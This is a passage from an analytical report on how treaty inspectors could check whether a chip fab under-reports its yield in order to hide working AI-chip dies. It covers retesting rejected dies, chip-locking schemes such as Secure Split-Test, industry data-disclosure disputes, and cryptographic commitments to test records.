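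Published predictions by outsiders are much less accurate. Epoch AI's range of 40 to 70 per cent for the B200's dies corresponds to defect densities between about 0.045 and 0.115, a spread seven times as large as the exaggeration in the false claim. Even researchers with a fab's own wafer maps have found the Poisson model biased. There seems to be no published trial of predicting yield at a fab that was trying to mislead the predictor, so how close an inspector could get is unknown.

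This method has a precedent in nuclear reprocessing, where it is easier to apply. When a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid, a little plutonium stays behind on the metal cladding. This accounts for 12 of Tokai's missing kilograms. Burr and colleagues describe a model that predicts this residue from the strength of the acid, the temperature and the time the fuel spends in it. Plants already measured the residue with neutron detectors but didn't compare the result with a prediction. Burr and colleagues argue that a diversion into a waste stream is easy to detect if the stream should contain very little plutonium and the prediction is good. A fab's rejects are a far larger stream, so many dies could be hidden among them even if the prediction is good. Burr and colleagues also note that international inspectors had no accepted way to authenticate the process data that operators supplied.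 A prediction made from a fab's machine logs would have the same weakness.

### Keeping the rejects and retesting a sample

Inspectors could find out how many dies actually failed instead of estimating how many were expected to fail. The fab would have to keep its rejected dies, and a record of how each one failed, until an inspector had retested a random sample.

If a share *f* of the rejects really work, a die picked at random is dead with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* such dies are all dead is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to *b*, the chance of missing the fraud that the inspector is willing to accept, gives

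*n* = ln(*b*) / ln(1 − *f*)

In the example, 22,450 of the 330,400 rejected dies work, so *f* is 6.8 per cent. With *b* at 5 per cent, *n* is 42.6, so an inspector who retested 43 dies would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked.

| Working dies among the month's rejects | Share of rejects | Retests for a 95% chance of finding one | Retests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
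| 22,450 | 6.8% | 43 | 66 |
| 3,304 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 386 | 0.12% | 2,563 | 3,940 |

The last row uses the number of H100s that could finish the draft treaty's banned training run in a month. The number of dies that must be tested hardly depends on the size of the pile. Testing 43 dies would be just as effective for 33 million rejects if the same share of them worked, although the number of hidden dies would then be a hundred times larger.

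The sample must be random across dies, even though picking a few whole wafers before the fab cuts them up would be more convenient and would rule out swapping dies after the wafers left the tester. The fab could put all its false rejects on 1,000 of its 10,000 wafers, which would then look like the bad lots that every fab has. An inspector would have to retest 29 random wafers to have a 95 per cent chance of including one of those 1,000.

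An inspector can count every scrapped wafer and read its serial mark, rather than taking a sample, because the example fab loses only about 500 a month, or 17 a day. The inspector would also check that each wafer had stopped at the step where the fab said it was ruined. Most scrapped wafers are half-finished and have no working circuits to test, so the inspector would test only those scrapped near the end of the line.

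#### If the good dies have gone

To use its hidden dies, a fab must eventually remove them from the pile. The count will then be 22,450 short, which an inspector can discover without a tester, unless the fab replaces them with dead dies.

The month's scrapped wafers would be more than enough if nobody kept track of them. Engineering wafers, rejects from before the agreement, or waste from another fab would also work. The store therefore has to take in scrapped and engineering wafers as well as rejects.

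The inspector should check that each sampled die is the one in the record, because counting alone can't expose a good substitute. Many processors carry an electronic serial number that gives their wafer and position, though it may be unreadable on a dead die. The needles used in testing also leave small scratches on the contacts, which a camera could record. The way a die fails is also evidence. If the record lists one faulty memory block but the die on the tester has a dead power supply, the factory should have to explain the mismatch. Once inspectors can recognise substitutes, the same sample-size formula applies, with substitutes instead of working dies making up 6.8 per cent of the pile.

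The inspector needs to control the dies from the moment they leave the tester. Inspectors could put rejects in boxes with tamper-evident seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Wasil and colleagues regard the IAEA's use of these seals as the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. Baker suggests requiring owners of chips in data centres and warehouses to keep them for a minimum time before shipping them on, so that they can't claim that a chip the inspector asks to see has just left. The same rule would work for stored rejects. However, a seal wouldn't reveal a miscount or a swap made before the box was sealed.

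A fab might also leave working dies in the pile but make them appear dead. A designer could include a hidden lock that stops the processor from responding until it receives a secret code. The dies would then fail the retest, and the fab could retrieve and unlock them later. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors examine chip designs for back doors and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match the approved design. Their aim was to protect monitoring devices built into the chips, but the same examination might find a lock. Such an examination would be difficult on a processor with tens of billions of transistors.

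#### When honest rejects pass

Finding one working die among the rejects wouldn't prove fraud. Dirt on a test needle can make a good die fail, and a die close to the limit may fail on a warm tester and pass on a cool one. If we assume that 2 per cent of an honest fab's rejects would pass a second test, a sample of 43 rejects would contain at least one working die 58 per cent of the time.

The inspector therefore needs a larger sample and a threshold. Suppose also that the retest recognises 95 per cent of working dies. In the example, about 8.3 per cent of rejects would then pass, compared with 2 per cent at an honest fab. An inspector who retested 150 rejects and questioned the fab when seven or more passed would catch the fraud 97 per cent of the time and wrongly question an honest fab 3 per cent of the time.

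Retest errors make small frauds much harder to find. Without them, retesting 2,563 dies was enough to give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 386 hidden dies. With them, the inspector would need to retest more than 180,000, over half the month's rejects. At an assumed five minutes per die, that would occupy 21 testers all month, whereas retesting 150 dies would take one tester half a day.

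Even that calculation assumes that the inspector knows the honest pass rate exactly. An error of half a percentage point would be equivalent to about 1,650 dies every month. This is the same kind of repeated error that makes yield predictions unreliable, but here it is less than a tenth of the size of the fraud. The inspector can also reduce it by measuring the honest rate directly, watching the fab test some wafers and then retesting the rejects at once. The inspector could also check why the fab rejected each die that passes the retest, since a die recorded as slightly too slow may be an honest borderline case, but one recorded as having a short circuit should not recover.

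The retest also needs an agreed pass mark, because a slower but useful processor would fail the fab's own strict one twice.

#### Storage

A month's rejects weigh about half a tonne and would take up little space. After sawing, the dies sit on sticky film stretched across a frame, and a machine lifts off the good ones. If the fab kept each frame with its rejects still in place, the inspector could compare the gaps with the test map. Assuming each frame is 40 centimetres square and takes up 1 centimetre of height, a month's 10,000 frames would fill 16 cubic metres, so a 20-foot shipping container would hold about two months' worth.

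The store would also create a confidentiality risk, because anyone who could count its contents would know the fab's exact yield, and every die carries a customer's design. Engineers would also want some of the rejects back to study. The example fab cuts up 1,200 dies a month for this purpose. If nobody checked that they were destroyed, the fab could hide up to 14,400 dies a year this way, so it would have to log each one and return the pieces.

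The parties could reduce these problems by crushing the rejects, with inspectors present, as soon as they had tested the sample. The store would then hold only a few weeks' rejects, and nobody could steal the crushed ones later. But if doubts arose a year later, inspectors would have nothing left to retest. Keeping a small random share of each month's rejects under seal would be a sensible compromise.

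### The cost of false alarms

A 3 per cent false alarm rate applies every month, so an honest fab would have a 32 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and 20 honest fabs would produce about eight a year between them. In this case, a larger sample would reduce the problem with little extra work. With 300 dies and a threshold of 14, the monthly rate falls to 0.3 per cent, or fewer than one false alarm a year across all 20 fabs, and the inspector would still miss the example's fraud less than 1 per cent of the time.

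Running several kinds of check also raises the false-alarm rate. Three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag an honest fab 14 per cent of the time. For this reason, Avenhaus and colleagues warned against using all six of their tests at once. They suggested using two, with stricter thresholds to limit the combined rate.

False alarms do more than waste inspectors' time, because they make honesty less worthwhile. Avenhaus and Zamir give a simple model of this, part of a body of work on the mathematics of verification that Avenhaus and Canty, in *Compliance Quantified*, treat at book length. Let the operator gain 1 by cheating undetected, lose *B* if caught, and lose *H* if falsely accused. If the false alarm rate is α, honesty costs *H*α on average. Rearranging their condition, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance of detection is greater than

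(1 + *H*α) / (1 + *B*)

Suppose the operator's loss from being caught is nine times its gain from cheating, and its loss from a false accusation is five times that gain. With no false alarms, a detection rate just above 10 per cent would deter the operator. The required detection rate rises to 12.5 per cent at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and to 26 per cent at a false alarm rate of 32 per cent.

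These penalties are assumptions, and a government might value a secret stock of chips far more than the model's operator values its plutonium. If the penalty for being caught only equaled the gain from cheating, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating. The model also has no stable outcome in which the operator never cheats, because the inspector would then have no reason to raise an alarm and cheating would become attractive again.

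How much trouble an alarm causes depends largely on how easily the two sides can resolve it. In 1985 Avenhaus and colleagues wrote that nuclear inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm. At Tokai, resolving one took years of argument and a $100 million clean-out. A fab that kept its rejected dies would have a quicker way to show that its claimed losses were real. If Page's test or a yield prediction raised a suspicion, the inspector could take a larger sample of the stored rejects before accusing anyone. If some of those dies worked, both sides could watch them run on a tester that neither of them owned.

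## Under-reported yield as a known problem in the chip industry

Many companies that design chips own no fab. They send each design to a foundry, which makes the masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), processes the wafers and usually runs the first tests. A dishonest foundry could tell its customer that fewer dies had passed than actually did, and sell the unreported ones itself. Hardware-security researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2001. Their best remedy can make a false yield report useless to the foundry, though it doesn't reveal the true yield.

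### Surplus chips and failed chips

Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* illustrates a foundry's temptation to make extra chips. Alice designs a chip and pays Bob's foundry for a certain number of copies. Bob already has the masks, so a further batch costs little, and Alice can't see how many chips he makes.

*Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) calls a chip overproduced if a foundry or packaging company sells it outside its contract with the design's owner. Either company could do this by hiding its yield. The paper puts defective and out-of-specification chips in a separate category. A defective chip gives a wrong response to a test after manufacture, and its maker should destroy or downgrade it. An out-of-specification chip may work but miss a limit, such as its rated speed. Both kinds become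 counterfeits when someone sells them as good.

The example fab could cheat in either way. The 22,450 working dies it records as rejects each month correspond to overproduction. If it set a strict pass mark and kept the slower dies, those would count as out-of-specification chips.

There seems to be no proven public case of a foundry under-reporting its yield to sell the surplus, and evidence of the practice is thin. According to Guin and colleagues, used chips sold as new and chips with false markings make up over 80 per cent of reported counterfeits. The rest fall into five other categories, including copied designs and forged paperwork. Guin and colleagues describe what an untrusted foundry could do but don't name one that has done it. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018), a set of university lecture slides, treats false yield claims as a standard threat but doesn't name such a foundry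 either.

That is only weak evidence that it never happens. A surplus chip that passed its tests comes from the same masks and machines as a legitimate one, so its buyer has little reason to complain. But a leading foundry would risk losing its biggest customers for modest extra revenue, while a state that wanted secret AI chips would weigh the risk differently.

### The reports about Samsung

The best-known allegation of false yield figures concerns Samsung Electronics. In February 2022 the Korean outlet Infostock Daily reported that the company was investigating whether current and former executives had falsified the yields of its 5- and 4-nanometre processes. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* relayed the story, in which an official familiar with the matter said that the foundry had struggled to keep up with orders, which had raised doubts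 about the yields it was thought to have reached.

Investigators reportedly also wanted to know what had happened to money meant for improving yields. *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss* (Farooqui, 2022) cited reports that only 35 per cent of the Qualcomm phone processors made on the 4-nanometre process worked, and that the yield for Samsung's own Exynos 2200 was even lower. Samsung replied that it carried out such management reviews regularly and could give no details.

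Wccftech noted that no other publication had corroborated the fraud claim. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues* also mentioned an allegation that the foundry was lying about yields, but it cited Korean media for the audit, so it adds little independent support.

Samsung acknowledged some of the production trouble. In March its chip chief, Kyung Kye-hyun, told shareholders that the foundry was improving its yield and "minimizing wafer losses" (The Korea Times, 2022). In April another executive, Kang Moon-soo, said on a conference call that the 5-nanometre process had reached a mature yield and that the 4-nanometre process, after a slow start, was improving as expected (Park and Kim, in *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority" (Comprehensive)*).

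In June Samsung replaced 10 senior executives, including the head of the foundry business. KED Global's unnamed sources attributed the reshuffle to the low yield of a new phone processor, but KED Global didn't report that anyone had falsified figures. Samsung doesn't appear to have published the audit's findings. The public record therefore supports the conclusion that yield improved late and management changed, but not that anyone committed fraud.

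The managers allegedly overstated the yield, whereas a chip inspector would worry about a fab understating it. When a fab overstates its yield, customers notice that the promised chips don't arrive. Understating the yield causes no such shortage. The example fab declares 269,600 good dies and delivers 269,600, so there would be no shortfall like the one that reportedly made Samsung suspicious.

### Locking each chip

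Designers are exposed to overproduction because a foundry needs a complete description of a chip to make it, as Koushanfar explains in *Hardware Metering*. Hardware metering covers methods of counting or controlling chips after manufacture. The simplest method is to give every chip a serial number and keep a list. Tehranipoor points out that this doesn't prevent overproduction, because the designer can spot a surplus chip only by getting hold of it and finding that its number isn't on the list. If a state kept its surplus chips in a secret data centre, outsiders couldn't check them.

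Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed in 2007 that chips should leave the fab locked. Their method uses the chip's control logic, which moves between a fixed set of states much as a lift moves between waiting, opening its doors and going up. The chip stores its current state in *k* one-bit memory cells, which can hold 2ᵏ different patterns. The designer adds enough cells to create far more patterns than the design needs, and turns the spare patterns into extra states in which the chip does nothing useful. Unlocking then works as follows:

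1. When the chip powers up, a small circuit turns tiny, uncontrollable differences between its transistors into a string of bits. These bits put the chip into one of the extra states.
2. The foundry reads the memory cells and sends the pattern to the designer.
3. The designer, who alone knows which inputs lead from one state to another, works out a sequence that ends at the normal starting state. That sequence is the key.
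4. The foundry enters the key and the chip starts working. The next chip almost certainly wakes in a different state and needs a different key.

The paper illustrates this with 5 working states and 27 extra ones. If every pattern were equally likely, a design this small would start up unlocked about one time in six. But each added cell doubles the number of patterns, so 30 extra cells would reduce the chance to less than one in a billion. The designer can also add "black hole" states with no way out, which would trap anyone guessing at random.

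The bits that identify a chip must also stay the same for years. Tehranipoor warns that age, temperature and electrical noise affect circuits of this kind. If the bits changed, an honest owner's key might stop working.

The larger problem is that the foundry needs the key to an ordinary lock of this kind before it can test the chip. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, point out that the foundry can then pretend that its yield is low and ask for more keys. Tehranipoor makes the same criticism of EPIC, a 2008 scheme in which each chip generates its own random cryptographic keys. A random key contains no information about whether the chip works, so the designer can't tell whether a request is for a good chip or a dead one.

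At the example fab, the designer would have to issue 600,000 keys a month just for the fab to test its dies. The fab would then report 330,400 failures, and the 22,450 good dies among them would already be unlocked. Even a perfect count of the keys would give the inspector only the number of dies on the wafers, which the inspector already knew.

### Letting the designer decide which dies pass

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) reversed the order of unlocking and testing. The foundry tests each die while it is still locked, and the die scrambles its test output so that only the designer can interpret it. The designer decides whether the die has passed and sends a key to unlock it only if it has.

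The first version was slow. The foundry had to send the designer a random number from each die and wait for a test key before it could begin. If each wait took ten seconds, an assumed figure, 600,000 dies would keep more than two testers idle all month, and the packaging company would face the same delay again. Rahman and colleagues' version, the Connecticut Secure Split-Test, removes the wait:

1. Each die generates a random number and stores it permanently. The number locks the die and scrambles its test results. The die gives the foundry only an encrypted copy, which the designer can decrypt.
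2. The foundry tests the dies and sends the designer a batch of results, with each die's identifier and encrypted number.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers and calculates what a faultless die with each number would have produced. Dies whose results match have passed.
4. The foundry sends those dies to be packaged. The designer supplies a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the packaging company can't skip its own test and send back the earlier results.
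5. The packaging company tests the finished chips. For each one that passes, the designer issues a key that works only on that chip.

Suppose the example fab tried to hide its 22,450 dies under this scheme. It could send false results for them, and the designer would mark them as failures. But the fab would gain nothing by understating its yield, because the dies would still be locked. The inspector could count the keys instead of trying to establish whether 44.9 per cent was the true yield.

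| What the inspector counts | Number in the example, before packaging losses | What happens to the 22,450 hidden dies |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of declared chips | 269,600 | They work, and nobody notices unless one turns up |
| Keys issued before testing | 600,000 | The fab has already unlocked them |
| Keys issued after a split test | 269,600 | They stay locked |

The same count would include wafers that the fab falsely reported as scrap or passed off as rework or engineering wafers, as long as they carried the locked design. The foundry would also no longer control the pass mark, because even a slow die would be unusable without a key. Test patterns alone don't reveal every shortcoming, so Tehranipoor suggests adding on-chip sensors to let the designer check other limits.

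AI processors would complicate this. Rahman and colleagues compare each die's result with that of a faultless die, but processors like the H100 have spare blocks so that faulty dies can still be sold. The designer would need a separate result for each block to know which dies were good enough. The foundry would also get less of the information about die failures that its engineers need to improve the yield, so the designer would presumably have to send diagnoses back.

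Rahman and colleagues estimated that the extra circuits would take up between about 0.02 and 1.6 per cent of the area of a chip with 10 million logic gates, depending on how thoroughly the circuits scrambled the results. The team tested the scrambling in simulation, on 40 copies of each of two standard test circuits. Several settings reached the target of changing half the output bits, which leaves an outsider unable to predict whether any given bit is true or inverted. This is encouraging, but the test circuits were tiny compared with an AI processor, and nobody had manufactured them. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) later extended the idea to protect companies that license parts of a design, as well as the chip's designer.

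### If someone breaks the lock

In 2019 locking still looked like the most broadly useful of the main defences. Knechtel and Patnaik (2019) compared it with disguising a chip's layout and splitting manufacture between foundries, and rated locking as the only one that, in its usual form, protected a design against a dishonest foundry, test facility and end user.

Researchers have also published many ways to defeat locks. Some attacks recover the key by comparing a locked design with the behaviour of an unlocked chip. Others involve altering the design before manufacture so that it leaks the key or ignores the lock. A foundry has the full design and makes the masks, so it is well placed to attempt either.

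Rahman and colleagues argue that tampering with their lock would be prohibitively expensive. That may be true for a company selling surplus chips, but a state could spread the cost over many hidden chips. If we assume that altering the design and making new masks would cost $50 million, spreading that over the example fab's 270,000 hidden dies a year would add less than $200 per die.

If the fab used the altered masks for all its wafers, the declared chips would differ from the approved design, and an inspector who compared a few under a microscope might notice. If it used them only for secret wafers, it could no longer take good dies from its declared wafers. With about 29 working dies on each wafer, it would then need around 770 secret wafers a month to obtain 22,450 dies, which is more than all the wafers it reports as scrap.

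An attack that recovered the keys without changing the chip would be worse for the inspector. The fab could then unlock every false reject while the official count of keys stayed at 269,600. The designer couldn't fix chips already made, and correcting the flaw in new ones could require new masks. Even under an agreement that used locks, there would therefore be good reason to keep the rejected dies and retest a sample.

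### Who would hold the keys

Secure Split-Test works commercially because the designer loses money when the foundry cheats. Under a treaty, the designer may want the hidden chips as much as the foundry does. It could issue 292,050 keys and report only 269,600 to the inspector. The inspector would then be relying on the designer's key records instead of the foundry's test records.

The danger depends on who controls the two companies. An American designer and a Taiwanese foundry have different owners and answer to different governments, so each is some check on the other. Huawei and SMIC are both Chinese, and a government that can give orders to both can make their records agree. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya expects distrust between the United States and China over chipmakers' records, and that distrust would extend to a log of keys.

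An international inspectorate could hold the keys instead. But if it took over the designer's whole role, it would need the test patterns and enough of the design to calculate the right answers, which companies would be very reluctant to share. It would also see the result for every die, and so learn the fab's exact yield.

A second lock might avoid most of this. In Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, each licensed block on a chip has its own lock, so several owners can control parts of the same chip. A treaty version could give one lock to the designer and another to the inspectorate. The designer would judge the test results, and the inspectorate would issue one key for each chip entered in the register. The inspectorate wouldn't need to know whether the chip worked, because a fab that requested a key for a faulty die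 would only use up its own allowance.

No existing scheme quite does this. Rahman and colleagues use one random number both to scramble the test results and to lock the chip, so a designer who could read the results could also calculate the key. Somebody would have to separate the two functions, and the inspectorate would then have to check that the designer hadn't built in a way to bypass the second lock.

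Governments would also worry about the key holder's other powers. Alkabani and Koushanfar's original method includes a way to disable chips remotely, and few states would let a foreign body switch off their data centres. The Connecticut version is less threatening because the chip stores its key permanently, so an inspectorate could refuse to activate new chips but couldn't turn off old ones. The inspectorate would still have to protect its secrets, since a state that stole them could unlock chips without adding to the count. Dividing control between rival governments would make theft harder, but any one of them could then delay the activation of another's chips.

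Guin and colleagues note that manufacturers can't readily add such protections to chips already in production, because new masks are expensive and a changed design may perform differently. An agreement could require locks in the next generation of AI processors, but fabs would keep making dies that work without a key until those processors replaced the current ones.

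## Confirming yield without disclosing it

An inspector who retests rejects, or counts the keys for locked chips, will probably learn the fab's yield. Foundries keep their yields secret from competitors and customers, so an agreement that exposed them would give foundries a good reason to resist inspection.

At the example fab, 44.9 per cent of dies work, or about 27 on each wafer. Assuming a wafer costs $9,000 to process, each good die costs the fab about $334, compared with $250 at a yield of 60 per cent. A customer who knew the actual yield would know how far the fab could cut its price. Customers who buy whole wafers usually know how many of their own dies work, but not the yield on other customers' wafers.

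A competitor could use the yield to judge how mature the process is. A rival with 0.15 killer defects per square centimetre, cutting that by 5 per cent a month, could work out that it was about eight months behind the example fab, which has 0.10. Someone who knew the yield and heard that a company had ordered 2,000 of the fab's wafers could also work out that the company would have about 54,000 processors to sell. In SMIC's case, the American government could also use the yield to judge how well its export controls were working.

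### The 2021 data request

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers about their supply chains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) lists 13 questions for producers and 13 for users. The department asked producers for their sales, order backlogs, delivery times, stocks and spare capacity, and for the top three customers for certain products. It did not ask for yield, wafer starts or scrap, though a company with a yield problem might have mentioned it under "bottlenecks".

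Chipmakers objected anyway. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, promised that the company would "definitely not leak" sensitive information, especially about customers (Cheng, 2021, *TSMC Weighs Response To U.S. Call For Supply Chain Disclosures*). *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quoted an unnamed source who feared that if all the requested data leaked, it would be "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". Memory chipmakers reportedly had more to lose than foundries, because many devices use the same memory design.

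Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act against companies that held back. TSMC filed three documents. Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reported that the public one gave TSMC's revenue and each chip type's share of production, but left out customers' names, inventories and bottlenecks. The other two were restricted, so TSMC may have told the government more than it showed its competitors. Samsung said that its contracts prevented it from disclosing customer information and that it had consulted the Commerce Department first (Bloomberg, *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*). The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix gave minimal detail on sales and inventories.

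The Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses and published some of its findings as medians. Buyers' median demand, for example, was up to 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. Publishing medians helps keep each company's figures confidential, but an inspector has to judge one particular fab.

### Subsidies and the foundry rule

In 2023, the US government asked for yields from companies seeking subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a law to encourage chipmaking in the United States. Applicants had to project their wafer numbers, output, yields and prices, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023). An executive at a Korean chipmaker called some of the requirements "hardly acceptable". Tom's Hardware's *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable* listed expected yields among the data that the companies saw as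 a threat to their trade secrets. The requirements may have been looser than these reports suggest, since Gibson Dunn's *CHIPS Act Update* (2023) said applicants could use their own financial models.

A company that leaves its yield blank can still reveal it through other figures. The CHIPS Program Office's *Small-Scale Supplier NOFO Full Application Financial Model Template Instructions* (2024), an optional guide for makers of materials and equipment, calculates revenue as capacity × utilisation × yield × price. Its illustrative second year has revenue of 1,100 units × 50% × 50% × $500, or $137,500. Anyone who knows the revenue, capacity, utilisation and price can calculate the yield.

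In January 2025 the US government introduced reporting on foundries' actual sales, after chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei through intermediaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to report every quarter on the advanced AI chips they made for "authorised" designers. These are companies that the government has not yet fully vetted and that are based in Taiwan or certain other countries. Each report includes the designer's name, the products, the quantity sold and a questionnaire to help expose front companies, which asks, for example, whether the customer lacks a website. Foundries don't have to report yield, wafer starts or scrap.

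They also don't have to report sales to 33 designers that the government had already approved, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Alphabet, so the reports miss most of the world's AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, says that the rule makes fabs the main collectors of information about their customers and that the bureau's capacity to enforce it is doubtful.

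Samsung said in 2021 that its contracts barred it from naming customers. Under the 2025 rule, a chip designer becomes authorised only if it agrees to supply the information that the foundry must pass on. An AI agreement could likewise make consent to yield checks a condition of having AI chips made.

The rule has since changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from mid-April to the end of December 2026. In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways a foundry can show that a chip is not restricted. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the effect depends on where the designer or its parent company is based.

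### Two counts that give the yield away

Suppose the example fab encrypted every test result but told the inspectorate that it had finished 10,000 wafers and registered 269,600 good dies. With 60 dies on a wafer, the inspectorate could still calculate the yield as 269,600 ÷ 600,000, or 44.9 per cent, so the encryption would not keep it secret.

An agreement that registers chips requires a count of the good ones. To keep its yield secret, the fab therefore has to hide the numbers of wafers and rejects from anyone who sees the register. Even then, an outsider who could estimate the number of wafers to within 10 per cent, perhaps from the fab's purchases, would know that the yield was between about 41 and 50 per cent.

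There seems to be no published scheme for confirming a fab's yield without disclosing it. The methods below are standard in arms control and cryptography, but their application to the example fab is a sketch.

### Inspectors who report only pass or fail

The simplest method is to let inspectors see everything at the fab but send only a pass or fail result to their headquarters. They would work in a room on site, comparing the wafer counts, test records and stored rejects. Nuclear inspectors already see plant operators' accounts, and the IAEA's 1972 model agreement obliges the agency to protect commercial secrets.

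This would protect designs and wafer maps, which are too large to memorise, but an inspector could easily remember a yield figure such as 44.9 per cent. The inspectorate could ban its staff from working for chip companies for some years after they leave, but that wouldn't help if an inspector was secretly working for a government.

A sealed computer could replace the inspector's judgement by reading the records and showing a green or red light. Researchers on nuclear disarmament have built prototypes of such devices, called information barriers, to check warheads without revealing their design. The fab's operator would worry that the computer contained a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors would worry that it always showed green. To reassure both, a manufacturer could supply ten identical machines, and the inspectors would choose one at random to use and several others to take apart. Someone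 who had rigged only one of the ten would have a one in ten chance that the inspectors would use it.

A red light would start a dispute that the result alone couldn't settle. Other governments would want evidence before they accused anyone, and the fab's operator would want to know what it had to explain. The parties would need to agree beforehand which records to open after a failed check, and to whom.

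### Yields measured against a secret baseline

The fab could instead publish its yield as an index. If *Y*₀ is the yield in a secret base month and *Y*ₜ the yield in month *t*, the index is

*I*ₜ = 100 × *Y*ₜ / *Y*₀

With a base yield of 42 per cent, a month at 44.9 per cent has an index of 107. The inspectorate could run Page's test on the index. A fab that began hiding 1,500 dies a month would lower its index by about 0.6 points.

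The index can't reveal misreporting that began in the base month. A fab that always overstates its defect density by 0.01 reports 92.3 per cent of its true yield every month. That factor appears in both *Y*ₜ and *Y*₀ and cancels out, so the index is the same as if the fab had reported honestly, even during a ramp.

The index also reveals more than it seems to. Yield can't exceed 100 per cent, so if the index ever reached 180, the base yield must have been below 56 per cent. A competitor who learned the actual yield for any one month could calculate it for all the others. Even without that figure, the index shows how fast the process is improving, which competitors would want to know.

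### Fixing the records before anyone asks

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. A fab that publishes the fingerprint of a yield record makes a cryptographic commitment, which means it can keep the record secret but can't alter it later without being caught.

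A test record has so few possible contents that an inspector could work out the result from its fingerprint, by computing the fingerprints of "wafer 4,117, die 23, pass" and "wafer 4,117, die 23, fail" and seeing which one matched. The fab prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before taking the fingerprint.

The fab can publish a single fingerprint instead of 600,000. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this for 20 rounds until one is left, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. To open one record, the fab reveals the record's contents, its random number and 20 neighbouring fingerprints, one from each round (about 640 bytes in total for the fingerprints). The inspector recalculates the root and checks that it matches the published one.

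The inspector could then choose some records at random, ask the fab to open them, and compare them with the dies. The fab has to commit to its records before the inspector chooses, because if it knew which dies would be examined, it could record those truthfully and falsify the others.

Opening records at random reveals the yield if the inspector draws from the whole list. About 67 of 150 records would belong to good dies, so the inspector could estimate the yield with a standard error of 4 percentage points. After a year of such draws, the error would fall to about 1.2 points, far better than any public estimate of an AI chip's yield. Drawing only from the rejects keeps the yield hidden, as long as nobody reveals how many rejects there are.

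#### A fingerprint of TSMC's chip identifiers

Foundries could start committing to their records before any agreement exists. nacicankaya wants TSMC to do so for the identifiers of all the AI chips it has made. The fab burns each chip's identifier, which includes its lot, into one-way fuses during wafer testing. Anyone with the finished circuit board can read the identifier without opening the chip's package. An attacker could corrupt it by blowing more fuses, but could change it to a chosen value only by rebuilding part of the circuit.

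TSMC would put the identifiers in a Merkle tree and publish a new root whenever it added a batch. It would keep the identifiers and batch sizes secret, but could show them to cleared inspectors later. This would cost almost nothing. Web browsers already rely on a similar system, with more than 2.5 billion entries since 2013, to detect forged security certificates.

The main purpose is to protect the records from later tampering. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. As nacicankaya points out, an insider who can copy secrets may also be able to erase the records of smuggled chips. Internal access controls might not stop an insider with a government's support, but an outsider with the old root would notice the change. The root would also be more credible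 if TSMC published it before any dispute, because nobody could then say that a government had pressed the company to alter the records.

The first record could itself be false. nacicankaya argues that this would require someone to have made secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to have pressured TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This is a good argument for chips that already exist, but it is much weaker for chips made under an agreement, because the state then has a motive to cheat when the fab writes the record.

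The proposal also covers the wrong dies for checking yield, because a list of chips made doesn't include good dies that the fab recorded as failures. If TSMC also committed to its reject records, it would preserve a history of yields from before anyone had a reason to overstate losses to an inspector. That history would be more valuable than the list because it would give inspectors an honest baseline they would otherwise lack. It would help most in the first year or two and lose value as new processes and products replaced the old ones.

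### Proving that hidden entries add up

A fingerprint fixes a record, but the inspector can't add fingerprints together. Another kind of commitment allows this. Let *m* be 1 if a die is good and 0 if it isn't, and let *r* be a secret random number. The fab publishes

*C* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are public numbers in a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to work back to the exponents. Multiplying the commitments for two dies gives

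*C*₁ × *C*₂ = *g*^(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

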